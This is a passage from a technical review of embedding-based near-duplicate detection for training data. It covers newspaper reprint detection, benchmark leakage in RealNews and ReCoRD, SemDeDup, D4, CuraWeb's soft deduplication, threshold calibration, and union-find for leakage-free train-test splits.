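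The study's second method, re-ranking, therefore uses both a bi-encoder and a cross-encoder. The bi-encoder first finds all pairs with a cosine similarity of at least 0.92, and the cross-encoder, trained on labelled pairs, then classifies each pair as duplicate or not. As with MinHash, the second step cannot recover pairs that the first step missed.

With either method, the accepted pairs become links in a graph. Silcock and colleagues used community detection to find groups in this graph. Community detection can separate groups joined by a few stray links, but for the bi-encoder, plain connected components did equally well.

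### The adjusted Rand index

Scoring a method means comparing its groups with the annotators' groups. The Rand index is the share of all article pairs on which two groupings agree, either by putting both articles in one group or by keeping them apart. The index is nearly useless when duplicates are rare, because a program that found no duplicates would agree with the annotators on 99.95% of the test pairs.

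The adjusted Rand index (ARI) corrects for agreement by chance. Let P be the number of pairs that the annotators put together, Q the number that the program puts together, S the number that both put together, and N the number of all pairs. Then

ARI = (S − PQ/N) / ((P + Q)/2 − PQ/N)

Here PQ/N is the value of S to expect by chance. The index is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for random ones.

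If the annotators group six articles as ABC, DE and F, then P = 4 and N = 15. If a program leaves C out of its group, then Q = 2 and S = 2, and the ARI is 0.59. If it instead merges the first two groups into ABCDE, then Q = 10 and S = 4, and the ARI is 0.31. The ordinary Rand index would be 0.87 in the first case and 0.60 in the second.

In a collection as large as the test set, PQ/N is tiny, so the ARI is almost the same as 2S/(P + Q), the F1 score for pairs. An ARI of 0.915 could mean that 8.5% of the program's pairs are wrong and it misses 8.5% of the true ones. Large groups dominate the score, since a story with 100 copies has 4,950 pairs and a story with two copies has one. The number of articles with a missed copy would be more informative about leakage.

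### Tuning the threshold on another day

For each method, Silcock and colleagues chose the threshold on the 1955 articles and then applied it to 1930 and 1974. Tuning it on the test days would have inflated the scores, because the threshold would have fitted the peculiarities of those days. The bi-encoder's score changed little when they varied its threshold.

Few developers have the resources to label a whole day of news. *Epstein Files Engine* (2026) describes a check that requires less labelling, used on a tool that helps journalists find new pages in a release of 2.7 million. The tool counts a page as a duplicate if its similarity to its nearest neighbour is at least 0.92. To test this cutoff, the developers labelled 400 pairs from four bands of similarity, taking more from the bands around 0.92, where mistakes are most likely. Of the pairs that the tool had called distinct, 1.4% were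 duplicates. At that rate, if the tool called a million pages distinct, it would miss 14,000 duplicates. The share of all duplicates missed also depends on how many duplicates there are.

### Embeddings against word overlap

Silcock and colleagues compared their two methods with MinHash and with a full calculation of the Jaccard similarity of every pair, both using three-word sequences. The table gives the ARI multiplied by 100.

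| Method | Whole test set | 1930 | 1974 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MinHash | 73.7 | 57.8 | 85.7 |
| Full word overlap | 75.0 | 44.7 | 88.6 |
| Bi-encoder | 91.5 | 86.1 | 95.7 |
| Re-ranking | 93.7 | 90.4 | 96.7 |

The embeddings' advantage is largest on the 1930 pages, where the scanned text is worse. On the cleaner pages from 1974, word overlap comes within about seven points of the bi-encoder. Calculating every overlap exactly hardly improves on MinHash's estimates, so the main problem is relying on word overlap, rather than MinHash's approximation of it.

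Duplicate pairs in the test set have an average Jaccard similarity of 0.30 on three-word sequences and 0.23 on five-word sequences. With an average of 0.23, at most 29% of the pairs can reach the cutoff of 0.8 that Lee and colleagues used for web pages. Almost a fifth of the pairs share no ten-word sequence. Lowering the threshold would join separate articles that quote the same speech.

Scanning errors only partly explain why word overlap scores lower than the bi-encoder. When Silcock and colleagues ran the text through an aggressive spelling corrector, the score for full word overlap rose from 75.0 to 81.1, but it was still ten points behind the bi-encoder. Shortening an article also lowers its Jaccard similarity to the original, even when every word is correct. Containment would suit shortened copies better, but the study did not test it.

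The MinHash baseline could also have been stronger. In *RETSim*, Zhang, Vallis and colleagues (2023) raised its score to 78.3 with two-word sequences and a new threshold. They also trained their own small network on web text with artificial typos and edits. It scored 83.1 without any labelled newspaper pairs by comparing chunks of 512 characters. The score fell to 70.4 when they averaged the chunks into one embedding per article, because one article in a pair is often much longer than the other.

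### What general-purpose embeddings measure

Before the extra training, S-BERT scored 70.0 on NEWS-COPY, lower than both word-overlap methods. Zhang and colleagues tested two other general-purpose models, which scored 73.0 and 74.2. They set a separate threshold for each model because the models' similarity scores are on different scales. The bi-encoder's lead over word overlap therefore comes from its training pairs, and a developer who switches from MinHash to a standard embedding model may gain nothing.

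General-purpose embedding models learn to match meaning, so they give similar embeddings to two agencies' reports of the same fire, although NEWS-COPY counts the reports as different. Training can make a model either separate such reports or group them. *News Deja Vu* (2024) trained the NEWS-COPY encoder on modern articles grouped by news story, so that separate reports of one event would count as similar again.

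Newer models have narrowed the gap but not closed it. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) had language models rewrite 200 news articles and compared the rewrites with independent reports of the same events. MinHash found 92% of lightly edited reprints and none of the rewrites. Depending on the embedding model, the median similarity to the original was 0.89 to 0.98 for rewrites, but also 0.84 to 0.94 for independent reports. The best embedding model ranked a rewrite above an independent report 97% of the time, compared with 99% for counting shared names, dates and numbers.

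All these methods did worse on journalists' own rewrites of agency stories and press releases, which usually add new material. Embeddings and cross-encoders ranked these rewrites above independent reports only 61% to 76% of the time, and counting shared names did no better. Overlap in five-word sequences ranked them higher 90% of the time, because some journalists keep long passages of the original. The comparison used 63 such rewrites and 100 independent reports, and none of the models was trained the way Silcock and colleagues trained theirs.

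### Which pairs the bi-encoder gets wrong

Silcock and colleagues examined 50 of the bi-encoder's false matches. In 48, the articles covered the same story but came from different agencies or were different pieces by one agency. The other two were labelling mistakes. Seven of the 50 involved the same two reports of a fire in Frederick, Colorado. One report gives the age of the oldest child killed as 12 and the other as 15. Each report had several copies, so confusing the two produced many wrong pairs.

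They also looked at 50 duplicates that the bi-encoder had missed:

| Reason | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Very poor scan | 16 |
| First paragraphs missing from one article | 15 |
| Middle of one article missing | 5 |
| One article cut very short | 4 |
| Labelling mistake | 4 |
| No obvious reason | 6 |

First paragraphs can go missing when a story continues on an inside page. They probably matter so much because the model processes only the first 512 tokens, so its input differs when two copies start at different points.

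For a train-test split, missed duplicates are more serious than false matches. Joining two reports of one fire only keeps them on the same side, whereas a missed copy can end up on the other side and leak. It therefore makes sense to set a lower similarity threshold for splitting than for counting reprints, as long as the groups don't become too large. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) applies the same reasoning to word overlap. It treats two training items as duplicates at a Jaccard similarity of 0.95, but lowers the threshold to 0.80 if one belongs to an evaluation.

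### Ten million articles and 900 neighbours

Word overlap is popular mainly because it is fast. To see whether embeddings could compete on speed, Silcock and colleagues ran both methods on 10 million newspaper articles, using a single graphics card (GPU) for the embedding model, a bi-encoder.

| Stage | Bi-encoder | MinHash |
|---|---|---|
| Computing embeddings | 8 h 39 min | none |
| Finding similar pairs | 3 h 5 min | 3 h 39 min |
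| Building the graph | 1 min 23 s | 55 s |
| Grouping | 2 s | 8 s |
| Total | 11 h 45 min | 3 h 40 min |

Computing the embeddings took most of the bi-encoder's running time, and a smaller model would shorten this stage. The FAISS library then ran an exact search, comparing each embedding with all the others (about 50 trillion pairs), which avoided the misses of an approximate index.

On a GPU, FAISS could not return every neighbour within a given distance, only a fixed number k of nearest neighbours. Silcock and colleagues therefore retrieved 900 per article and discarded those beyond the threshold. If an article had more than 900 duplicates, some would be missing from its list, but no article in the labelled data had more than 200 copies, and the average for reprinted articles was 6.3. Even an incomplete list may do little harm, because the missing copies are often linked to the group through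 other members.

This margin is enough for agency stories but not for all text. When Silcock and colleagues later applied the encoder to 138 million articles for *Newswire*, it also grouped local templates, such as church schedules and football rosters, which papers reuse for years. They filtered these out by date and newspaper, because copies of an agency story appear in different papers at about the same time, while a template has many dates and often recurs in one paper. A developer can check whether k is too small by looking for articles whose kth neighbour is still within the threshold.

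In the 10 million articles, the bi-encoder found 810,080 groups averaging 6.41 copies, close to the labelled figure. MinHash found 486,460 groups averaging 11.55 copies, probably because false links had merged unrelated stories. For this run, it used 15 bands of two values and did not check the matches afterwards, so a pair with a Jaccard similarity of only 0.1 had a 14% chance of being linked. The group sizes are only indirect evidence, because nobody has labelled the 10 million articles.

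### Leakage in RealNews and SuperGLUE

Silcock and colleagues then used the bi-encoder, with its newspaper threshold, to look for leakage in modern text. They compared the training set and the 13,863-article development set of C4's RealNews portion, which has about 13 million articles. The bi-encoder found a match for 903 development articles, and MinHash found one for 88. In a sample of 50 of the bi-encoder's matches, 16% were false, many of them updated stories. If the sample is representative, about 760 articles, or 5.5% of the development set, had a real duplicate in training.

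The comparison is somewhat unfair to MinHash. With the newspaper settings, it produced 40 times as many pairs as the bi-encoder, so Silcock and colleagues switched to ten-word sequences and a Jaccard threshold of 0.8. With these stricter settings, six changed words scattered through a 500-word article are enough for MinHash to miss a copy. Lee and colleagues' settings, which use five-word sequences, would probably have found more duplicates. The web articles have no labels, so it is unknown how many duplicates both methods missed.

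The same search covered SuperGLUE, a set of eight language-understanding tests. In ReCoRD, the one test made entirely from news, the bi-encoder found matches in the RealNews training set for 519 of 7,132 texts, compared with two for MinHash. In a sample of the bi-encoder's matches, 3% were false. The bi-encoder found a total of 21 matches in the other seven tests, so it does not seem to produce many matches by chance.

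Each ReCoRD question gives part of a news article and a further sentence with a name missing. One asks whose family had received documents about a police shooting in Minneapolis. RealNews contains a longer version of that article, including the further sentence with the name filled in. A model trained on RealNews may therefore have seen both the passage and the answer.

To test whether near-duplicates in training data helped, Silcock and colleagues gave 100 ReCoRD questions to GPT-3, an OpenAI model trained on web text that included RealNews. It correctly answered 84% of the 50 questions with a near-duplicate and 70% of the 50 without one. With so few questions, the standard error of the difference is about 8 points, so the 14-point gap could be due to chance. The questions with near-duplicates may also have been easier, and the test included no model trained without RealNews for comparison.

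## SemDeDup and CuraWeb: choosing a cosine threshold for web text

Silcock and colleagues could tune their threshold on labelled newspapers and compare every article with every other, but web collections have no labels and are often too large for an exhaustive search. *SemDeDup* (Abbas, Tirumala and colleagues, 2023) made the search efficient enough for hundreds of millions of items, but its threshold was set by how much data the team wanted to keep. *CuraWeb* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) later checked how many of the pairs at each level of similarity were actually duplicates.

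### Comparing only within clusters

SemDeDup first computes an embedding for every item. Abbas and colleagues embedded images with CLIP, which places images and captions in a common space, and text with a small language model called OPT. SemDeDup then sorts the embeddings into k clusters with k-means. K-means starts with k centre points, assigns each embedding to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats the last two steps. Finally, SemDeDup computes the cosine similarity of every pair inside each cluster and treats a pair as duplicates if the similarity is above 1 − ε. With ε = 0.05, for example, the threshold is 0.95.

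The main experiments used LAION-440M, which has 440 million captioned web images and therefore about 97 quadrillion pairs. If 50,000 clusters were all the same size, each would hold 8,800 images and 39 million pairs. The total would be 1.9 trillion pairs, fewer by a factor of 50,000. Real clusters are uneven, so the actual reduction is smaller. One cluster contained about 318,000 copies of an "Image not found" icon, which make as many pairs as 1,300 average clusters.

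More clusters mean fewer comparisons but slower clustering. When Abbas and colleagues increased the number of clusters from 10,000 to 70,000, the comparison time fell from 2 h 20 min to 1 h 10 min on 64 GPUs, while the clustering time rose from about 2.5 to 9 hours on 8 GPUs. With 50,000 clusters, the whole procedure used about 1% of the computing time needed to train a CLIP model on the full collection.

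To decide which copy to keep, the program sorts each cluster by distance from the centre, farthest first, and deletes every item that matches an earlier one in the list. This favours the least typical copy, on the theory that unusual examples teach a model more. The choice hardly mattered. With 40% of the images left, models scored 66.9% on ImageNet, a standard image recognition test, whether the program kept the farthest copy or a random one, and 66.7% when it kept the nearest. Developers can therefore choose the copy by other criteria. *Cosmos World Foundation Model Platform for Physical AI* (2025), for example, keeps the highest-resolution copy of each training video.

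The program doesn't always keep exactly one item per group. Suppose A matches B and B matches C, but A and C don't match. In the order A, B, C, the program keeps only A. It removes C for matching B, even though B is already marked for deletion. In the order A, C, B, it keeps both A and C. This is fine for thinning, but for a group split, a developer should pass the matching pairs to union-find instead of deleting anything.

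### Duplicates on either side of a border

SemDeDup never compares two items in different clusters, however similar they are. For example, suppose embeddings have two dimensions and two cluster centres point at 0° and 20°, so the border between them is at 10°. Embeddings at 9° and 11° have a cosine similarity of 0.999, but SemDeDup never compares them. It does compare embeddings at −9° and 9°, whose similarity is only 0.951.

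Exact copies have identical embeddings and so always end up in the same cluster. The gap affects only altered copies.

To estimate how many duplicates SemDeDup misses when it searches only within clusters, Abbas and colleagues took 2,000 of the 50,000 clusters and also searched the 20 clusters nearest to each. At the threshold that keeps 63% of the images, SemDeDup found 94.6% of the duplicates. At the looser threshold that keeps 40%, it found 89.0%, because a wider search radius crosses more cluster borders. Using only 10,000 clusters raised these figures by at most two percentage points.

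These missed pairs matter little when thinning a dataset, but they matter more when splitting it into training and evaluation sets. Searching neighbouring clusters as well would catch most of them, and graph-based indexes have no fixed cluster borders.

### Results on images

Abbas and colleagues trained CLIP models on LAION-440M deduplicated at several thresholds and compared them with models trained on random subsets. Every model made 32 passes over its data, so halving the data also halved the training time. The table gives each model's ImageNet accuracy.

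| Images kept | Cosine threshold | SemDeDup | Random subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | none | 68.7% | none |
| 80% | 0.999 | 68.8% | 68.3% |
| 63% (random: 60%) | 0.93 | 68.7% | 66.1% |
| 50% | 0.876 | 68.3% | not tested |
| 40% | 0.835 | 66.9% | 64.8% |
| 20% | 0.74 | 60.2% | 58.9% |

SemDeDup could remove a fifth of LAION's images at a cosine threshold of 0.999, probably because the dataset had only been deduplicated by web address. Many of the duplicates this missed were product photos that several shops had cropped or framed differently. At lower thresholds, SemDeDup also removed pictures of different objects of the same kind, and accuracy eventually fell.

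Average accuracy across 24 image tasks rose from 54.1% to 55.7% when the program kept 63% of the images. This gain is uncertain because handwritten digit recognition alone accounts for 0.6 of the 1.5 points, and scores on that task varied between 19% and 49% from model to model without a clear pattern. The ImageNet results are steadier and support the more modest conclusion that about a third of the collection added nothing.

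### Results on C4

The gains on C4 were smaller, partly because its makers had already removed many copies. Abbas and colleagues trained language models with 125 million parameters for one pass over part of C4, so a model with less data also got less training. The table gives perplexity (lower is better) on a mixture of validation texts such as books, news and patents, averaged over three runs.

| Data kept | SemDeDup | Random subset | Lee and colleagues' MinHash method |
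|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 47.1 | 47.1 | 47.1 |
| 96% | 47.2 | 47.8 | 47.3 |
| 80% | 49.0 | 50.7 | not tested |
| 20% | 70.2 | 95.1 | not tested |

When 96% of the data is kept, the difference between SemDeDup and MinHash is smaller than the variation between runs. According to a caption in the paper, SemDeDup with 80% of the data performs as well as MinHash with 96%, but the paper's figures, 49.0 and 47.3, contradict this. SemDeDup clearly beats random deletion, especially when little data remains.

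Models trained for multiple passes over the data SemDeDup kept matched the perplexity of a model trained on the full dataset, with up to 10–15% less computation. The saving was about 5% when SemDeDup kept 80% of the data, and larger after heavier pruning.

In both collections, Abbas and colleagues chose ε to produce a dataset of a given size. They tried two values on a tenth of the clusters and interpolated between them. This is a reasonable way to meet a computing budget, but it doesn't show whether the deleted items were duplicates.

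### D4: removing the most typical documents too

*D4* (Tirumala, Simig and colleagues, 2023) added a diversification step to SemDeDup for language models. It first runs SemDeDup and keeps 75% of the documents. It then clusters those again and deletes the ones closest to the cluster centres, which are the most typical. In the main experiment, this left a quarter of the original collection.

The second clustering is necessary because template pages attract cluster centres. If thousands of nearly identical shoe advertisements form their own cluster, a page's distance from the centre shows how closely it follows the template rather than how typical it is of a topic. Tirumala and colleagues got clearly worse results when they skipped the second clustering.

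The D4 paper compares D4 with random selection at a fixed amount of training text, so D4 chose its documents from a source four times as large as the training set. A 6.7-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens selected by D4 needed about 20% fewer steps to reach the same perplexity as the model trained on randomly selected text, and its average accuracy on 16 language tasks was two points higher. The shorter training saved about 4,300 GPU hours, but computing the embeddings took 888.

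D4 also made repeated training on the same text more useful. Models with 1.3 billion parameters had a perplexity of 16.27 on non-web text after one pass over 40 billion randomly chosen tokens. Two passes over 20 billion randomly chosen tokens gave 16.39, while two passes over 20 billion tokens chosen by D4 gave 16.10.

However, D4 made perplexity worse on validation sets taken from the web. Tirumala and colleagues found that these validation pages were unusually close to training pages in embedding space, and that perplexity worsened most on the closest pages, which had been the easiest. They therefore question whether such sets measure performance on new text. Leakage would explain the pattern, but so would a simpler cause. Typical web pages have close neighbours, so D4 deletes them and its models get less practice on them.

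### What followed

SemDeDup has since become a standard step. The documentation for NVIDIA's data curation software describes the same procedure, from embedding to keeping one document per group, and cites Abbas and colleagues. The Cosmos developers applied SemDeDup to video with 10,000 clusters and removed about 30% of their training data.

More recent work suggests that semantic duplicates matter more as models and collections grow. In *Scale Dependent Data Duplication*, Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026) computed the direction in which training on each of 1,000 web texts would change a model's parameters. In small models, this direction depended mostly on surface features such as language and capitalization. In more capable models, a text and its translation changed the parameters in similar directions, so the model learned less that was new from the translation.

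They also embedded 192 million web documents and measured each one's similarity to its nearest neighbour in samples of different sizes. Similarity rose slowly as the samples grew to about a million documents, and much faster above ten million. A threshold that removes few documents from a small sample may therefore remove many from the full collection. Abbas and colleagues' tuning method avoids this problem because it uses every document in a tenth of the clusters.

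### The same cosine in different models

A threshold also depends on the embedding model. Tacheny (2026), in *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?*, applied six common models to 1,379 sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity on a scale from 0 to 1. People rated 24.5% of the pairs at 0.8 or higher. The table shows what a cosine threshold of 0.8 does in three of the models.

| Embedding model | Pairs at or above 0.8 | Of these, rated 0.8 or higher by people |
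|---|---|---|
| all-mpnet | 17.5% | 73.4% |
| bge-base | 41.8% | 52.3% |
| gte-base | 84.5% | 29.0% |

All six models rank the pairs roughly correctly, but they spread their scores differently. Training can leave all of a model's embeddings pointing in similar directions, so even unrelated texts have a high cosine similarity.

Tacheny corrected this with a function that converts each model's cosine s into a human rating:

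g(s) = 1 / (1 + e^−(as + b))

The values of a and b come from fitting the function to 5,749 other rated pairs, separately for each model. After this correction, 80% to 85% of the pairs scoring at least 0.8 also had human ratings that high, whichever model produced the embeddings. Because g always increases with s, it keeps the pairs in the same order, so using it amounts to choosing a separate cosine threshold for each model. The converted scores no longer matched human ratings on two datasets with different rating instructions, so a developer needs labels that follow the task's own definition of a duplicate.

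Developers nevertheless borrow thresholds. *GSM-SEM* (2026), a benchmark of reworded maths problems, uses 0.85 and justifies it by citing earlier literature, some from 2003 and 2011. *An Approach for Embedding-Guided Function Reuse Detection in Embedded C Software* (2026), a study of reused program code, sets the threshold separately for each model. A strong match starts at 0.71 in one small model and at about 0.92 in another. The study tries 200 thresholds and picks the highest one that still gives the maximum number of confirmed matches. This method requires no labels, but it relies on other checks to confirm a match, which are rarely available for web text.

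### CuraWeb's similarity bands

Li and colleagues at Meituan built CuraWeb from twelve years of English web pages. They object to a fixed cosine cutoff such as 0.95 partly because the same value corresponds to a different degree of similarity in each embedding model. They also argue that specialist documents share so much terminology that a single high similarity score is weak evidence of copying.

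For each of four embedding models, CuraWeb collected pairs of texts with cosine similarities between 0.90 and 1.00, divided them into bands 0.01 wide, and had GPT-4o judge which pairs were duplicates. With jina-v3, more than 40% of the pairs in the high bands were not duplicates, apparently because texts with similar openings got similar embeddings. CuraWeb chose EmbeddingGemma-300m, for which a higher similarity was the most reliable sign of a duplicate.

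Even this model made many mistakes. GPT-4o rejected 37.5% of the pairs at 0.99 and above, and over half of those between 0.95 and 0.96, so deleting everything above 0.95 would remove many distinct documents. The error rates are probably this high because MinHash had already removed the easy duplicates from CuraWeb. In an uncleaned collection, pairs near 1.00 would include many plain copies. The rates also depend on GPT-4o's judgement, and Li and colleagues report no comparison with human labels for these pairs.

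### Adding up penalties

CuraWeb's soft deduplication requires more than one match before it deletes a document. After k-means clustering, the program takes a batch of documents from a cluster. If two documents in the batch are extremely similar, it sets the later one aside. For each document left in the batch, it then adds penalty points to every similar unprocessed document in the cluster, with more points for higher similarity. Once a document has 10 points, the program marks it as a duplicate.

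The table gives the points and the share of wrong matches in each band, for single pairs and after the points are added up.

| Cosine similarity | Points | Wrong, single pair | Wrong, soft deduplication |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99–1.00 | 8 | 37.5% | 28.0% |
| 0.98–0.99 | 7 | 34.8% | 21.9% |
| 0.96–0.98 | 6 | 42.2% | 23.1% |
| 0.95–0.96 | 5 | 54.5% | 29.7% |
| 0.94–0.95 | 4 | 65.8% | 35.5% |
| 0.92–0.94 | 3 | 71.6% | 34.5% |
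| 0.90–0.92 | 2 | 85.0% | 44.4% |

A document with a single match at 0.995 gets 8 points and stays. A further match at 0.91 brings it to 10, and the program deletes it.

Wrong matches often have a common cause. A page listing one state's tax rates resembles the pages for all the other states, so if one of these matches is wrong, the rest probably are too. Li and colleagues argue that errors become exponentially rarer as the number of required matches grows, which would be true if the errors were independent. In that case, two matches in the top band would both be wrong 14% of the time (0.375²). The actual figure is 28%, although some of the extra matches may come from lower bands, where errors are more common.

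Soft deduplication can also delete documents that a fixed cutoff would keep. Five matches at 0.91 are enough for deletion, although 85% of pairs in that band are not duplicates and none of the five would count as a match at a cutoff of 0.95. Documents in a crowded specialist field, which Li and colleagues wanted to protect, are the most likely to have five such neighbours.

A document with only one near-duplicate can get at most 8 points, so the points alone never remove either document in an isolated pair. This suits thinning but makes the method unsuitable for separating training and test data, because most groups of near-duplicates may be pairs, as they were in C4.

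### What CuraWeb removed

| Step | Documents left | Removed by this step |
|---|---|---|
| Raw pages | 184.9 billion | none |
| Exact duplicates | 41.4 billion | 77.6% |
| Blocked websites | 39.1 billion | 5.5% |
| Quality filters | 23.3 billion | 40% |
| MinHash | 8.0 billion | 65.8% |
| Soft deduplication | 6.4 billion | 19.4% |

The last step removed about 1.55 billion documents. If the error rates in the bands apply to these deletions, at least 340 million of them were not duplicates by GPT-4o's standard.

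Li and colleagues conclude that deduplication did not suppress any subject, because the overall spread of topics hardly changed. However, the share of science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) documents fell from 25.1% to 19.5%. Given the totals, deduplication deleted about 37% of STEM documents and only 13% of the others. Some of the deleted STEM documents were surely redundant, since calculators and conversion tables come in thousands of versions, but the published figures don't show how many of the rest were worth keeping.

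When Li and colleagues trained models with 3 billion parameters, leaving out the semantic step lowered the average benchmark score throughout training, which they attributed to templates. After 200 billion tokens, the model trained on the finished corpus averaged 48.1% on ten benchmarks, against 46.3% for DCLM, the best of four public collections. The lead comes from the whole pipeline, which includes quality filters and a sampling step that favours informative pages. The experiments support removing semantic duplicates from this corpus, but they don't test whether adding up penalties, as soft deduplication does, makes a better model than a fixed cutoff. Experiments with FineWeb have shown that the benefit of removing repeated pages from web text varies.

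A related method, *SoftDedup* (2024), avoids deletion by reweighting the training data, much like the weight of 1/c that Allamanis suggested for program files.

### Names, numbers and negations

Embeddings summarize a whole text, so a small difference that changes the meaning may barely affect the cosine. In C4, Abbas and colleagues found a cluster of placeholder pages that were identical except for a person's name. Removing all but one loses almost nothing, because the pages contain no other information about these people. The tax pages in CuraWeb are also nearly identical, but the values that differ are their main content. If only one state's page is kept, the training data may not include the other states' rates.

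Negations pose a similar risk. "This medicine is safe during pregnancy" and "This medicine is not safe during pregnancy" share a topic and nearly all their words, so a model trained to match topics may place them close together. Before deleting anything, a developer can compare the numbers, names and negations in each matching pair and keep both texts if these differ. When splitting the data into training and evaluation sets, the developer can keep both sentences in the same set.

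### Whom deduplication removes

Deletion can also change how well a collection represents different groups of people. In *FairDeDup*, Slyman, Lee and colleagues (2024) trained CLIP models on the 375 million images of LAION-400M that were still online, and on half of those images, chosen by SemDeDup. Overall accuracy was almost the same. They then compared how well the models recognized the occupations of people from different groups in photographs.

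The average gap between masculine-looking and feminine-looking people grew from 10.4 to 11.3 percentage points after SemDeDup, and the largest gap for any occupation grew from 30.3 to 34.6 points. For lighter and darker skin, the average gap grew from 10.0 to 11.2 points, but the largest gap shrank slightly. Gaps between age groups also shrank. The comparison used only one model for each version of the data, so differences of about a point could be due to chance.

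In a smaller experiment, Slyman and colleagues measured the deletions directly by running SemDeDup on labelled photographs of people, with ten different random clusterings. The share of people outside the largest gender category fell from 32.9% to 31.9%, with similar drops for skin tone and age. These changes were small but consistent across the clusterings.

FairDeDup finds the same groups of duplicates as SemDeDup but changes which copy it keeps. It starts with descriptions of 110 combinations of gender, age, skin tone, race and ethnicity, and tracks how well the images kept so far in a cluster match each one. From the next group of duplicates, it keeps the image that best matches the least represented description. The largest gender gap with FairDeDup was 29.8 points, slightly below the 30.3 for the full data. However, the average gap between middle-aged and younger people grew from 6.3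 to 7.5 points.

FairDeDup can only choose among the duplicates it finds, and it relies on the embedding model to recognize the groups, so it inherits that model's biases. For example, if k-means puts male and female dancers in separate clusters, it cannot balance the two.

### Setting a threshold

A developer can set a threshold with a few hundred labels. They first define a duplicate for the task, including whether pages with different numbers can count as duplicates. They then search the full collection with the embedding model they plan to use and group the resulting pairs into bands by similarity. Next, they label a random sample from each band, either by hand or with a language model whose judgements a person has checked. The share of duplicates in each sample estimates that band's precision, p.

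Sampling documents and taking a close neighbour of each is better than sampling from all pairs. A template shared by 300,000 pages produces 45 billion pairs, which would dominate the sample.

The choice of threshold then depends on the cost of each error. Let M be the cost of missing a duplicate and F the cost of treating two distinct documents as duplicates. Accepting the pairs in a band as duplicates is worthwhile if p · M is greater than (1 − p) · F, that is, if

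p > F / (F + M)

Suppose labelling gives these results:

| Cosine similarity | Pairs | Precision | Duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98–1.00 | 10,000 | 95% | 9,500 |
| 0.94–0.98 | 20,000 | 80% | 16,000 |
| 0.90–0.94 | 50,000 | 40% | 20,000 |
| 0.86–0.90 | 200,000 | 6% | 12,000 |

In thinning, a false match deletes a document that the model could have learned from, whereas a missed duplicate only wastes a little training. If a false match is three times as bad, F = 3 and M = 1, and a band needs a precision above 75%. The threshold is therefore 0.94. Of the pairs above it, 85% are duplicates, but more than half of all duplicates in the table score below it.

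When splitting data, missing a duplicate is worse than accepting a false match, as it was with the newspaper articles. If it is 20 times as bad, then F = 1 and M = 20, so a precision above 4.8% is enough and the threshold falls to 0.86 or lower. Only about a fifth of the accepted pairs are duplicates, but the lowest band alone adds 12,000 duplicates that a threshold of 0.90 would miss.

That band needs the most labels. With 200 labelled pairs, the standard error of its precision would be 1.7 points, so the true value could easily be below 4.8%. If the lowest band still passes, the developer should label a lower one, because the table omits duplicates below the searched range. For benchmark questions, *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* puts the practical cutoff as low as 0.5 to 0.6 in its embedding model.

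These consequences apply to a single pair of documents. In a training/evaluation split, they hold only while the groups of matched documents stay small, because each false match can merge two whole groups.

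## Doc2Dial and MyFixit: when linked documents merge into one group

Doc2Dial is a collection of 488 government-service documents, cut into 31,602 short passages. A developer trying to split it without leakage could keep matching passages together or keep each document's passages together. Either rule alone produces at least hundreds of groups, none with more than 1.6% of the passages. Zheng and Xu (2026) found in *A Symmetric Layer-Union Audit of Component Collapse in Hierarchical Procedural Corpora* that applying both rules puts 98.8% of the passages into one group.

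### Union-find

Bernard Galler and Michael Fischer described union-find in 1964. The algorithm stores one pointer from each document to its parent, another document in the same group. One document per group, the root, points to itself instead. At the start, every document is its own root.

The two operations are find and union. Find follows the pointers from a document until it reaches the root. Two documents are in the same group if they have the same root. Union takes a link, finds the roots of the two documents it connects and, if the roots differ, points one at the other.

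Long chains of pointers would make find slow, so two refinements keep them short. Union by size points the root of the smaller group to the root of the larger one. With path compression, once find reaches the root, it points each document it passed directly to the root.

Suppose eight documents, A to H, have seven links with a cosine similarity of at least 0.85. The table shows each document's parent after each link is added. When a link joins two groups of the same size, the root of its first document becomes the root of the merged group.

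| Link (similarity) | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H |
| A–B (0.97) | A | A | C | D | E | F | G | H |
| C–D (0.95) | A | A | C | C | E | F | G | H |
| B–D (0.93) | A | A | A | C | E | F | G | H |
| E–F (0.92) | A | A | A | C | E | E | G | H |
| D–F (0.88) | A | A | A | A | A | E | G | H |
| C–F (0.87) | A | A | A | A | A | A | G | H |
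| G–H (0.86) | A | A | A | A | A | A | G | G |

The link B–D joins two pairs. The root of B is A and the root of D is C, so C now points to A, and D reaches A in two steps. At the next link involving D, D–F, the find operation follows D to C to A, then points D directly at A. The root of F is E. E's group has two members and A's has four, so E points to A. The link C–F merges nothing because both documents already have the root A, but it shortens F's path to A.

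Each merge reduces the number of groups by one, so eight documents and six merges leave two groups: A to F, and G with H. Processing the links in another order could change the pointers but not the groups.

Union by size keeps paths short even without path compression. A document moves one step further from its root only when its group joins one at least as large, so its group at least doubles each time, which can happen at most 19 times in a collection of a million documents. *Simpler Analyses of Union-Find* (Huang, Nie and colleagues, 2023) uses the same doubling to analyse the faster version with path compression. According to the history in *Simplified and Verified* (2025), Tarjan and van Leeuwen proved that n documents and m find operations take time proportional to at most n + m · α, where α is the inverse Ackermann function. Since α is at most 4 for any collection that could exist,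 the running time is practically linear.

The program needs only a parent and a size for each document, so it can read billions of links from disk one at a time and discard each one after use. It can't efficiently undo a merge, so a developer who finds a false link has to rebuild the groups without that link.

A program can also skip comparing two documents that are already in the same group, because a link between them would change nothing. Oga, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Critical Mass*, needed this shortcut to group 227,690 molecules, which make 25.9 billion pairs. They link two molecules if turning one into the other takes fewer than ten units of change to the chemical bonds, which is slow to calculate exactly. Quick estimates ruled out 87% of the pairs. Of the remaining 3.35 billion, 97.8% were pairs of molecules already in the same group. After one more quick test, only 11.5 million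 pairs needed the exact calculation, and the groups were the same as if the program had compared every pair. The same shortcut would work for texts if the slow step were a cross-encoder.

### The no-crossing guarantee

Union-find groups documents into the connected components of the similarity graph. If a developer assigns each component whole to either training or test, no pair with similarity at or above the threshold is split between the two sets, because the documents in every such pair are linked and therefore belong to the same component.

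No finer grouping gives this guarantee. If a grouping divides a component, the chain of links between documents in different groups must include two directly linked documents that are also in different groups. If those groups land on opposite sides of the split, a pair above the threshold crosses the boundary. A random assignment of groups could avoid every such crossing only by putting the whole component on one side, as the component split always does.

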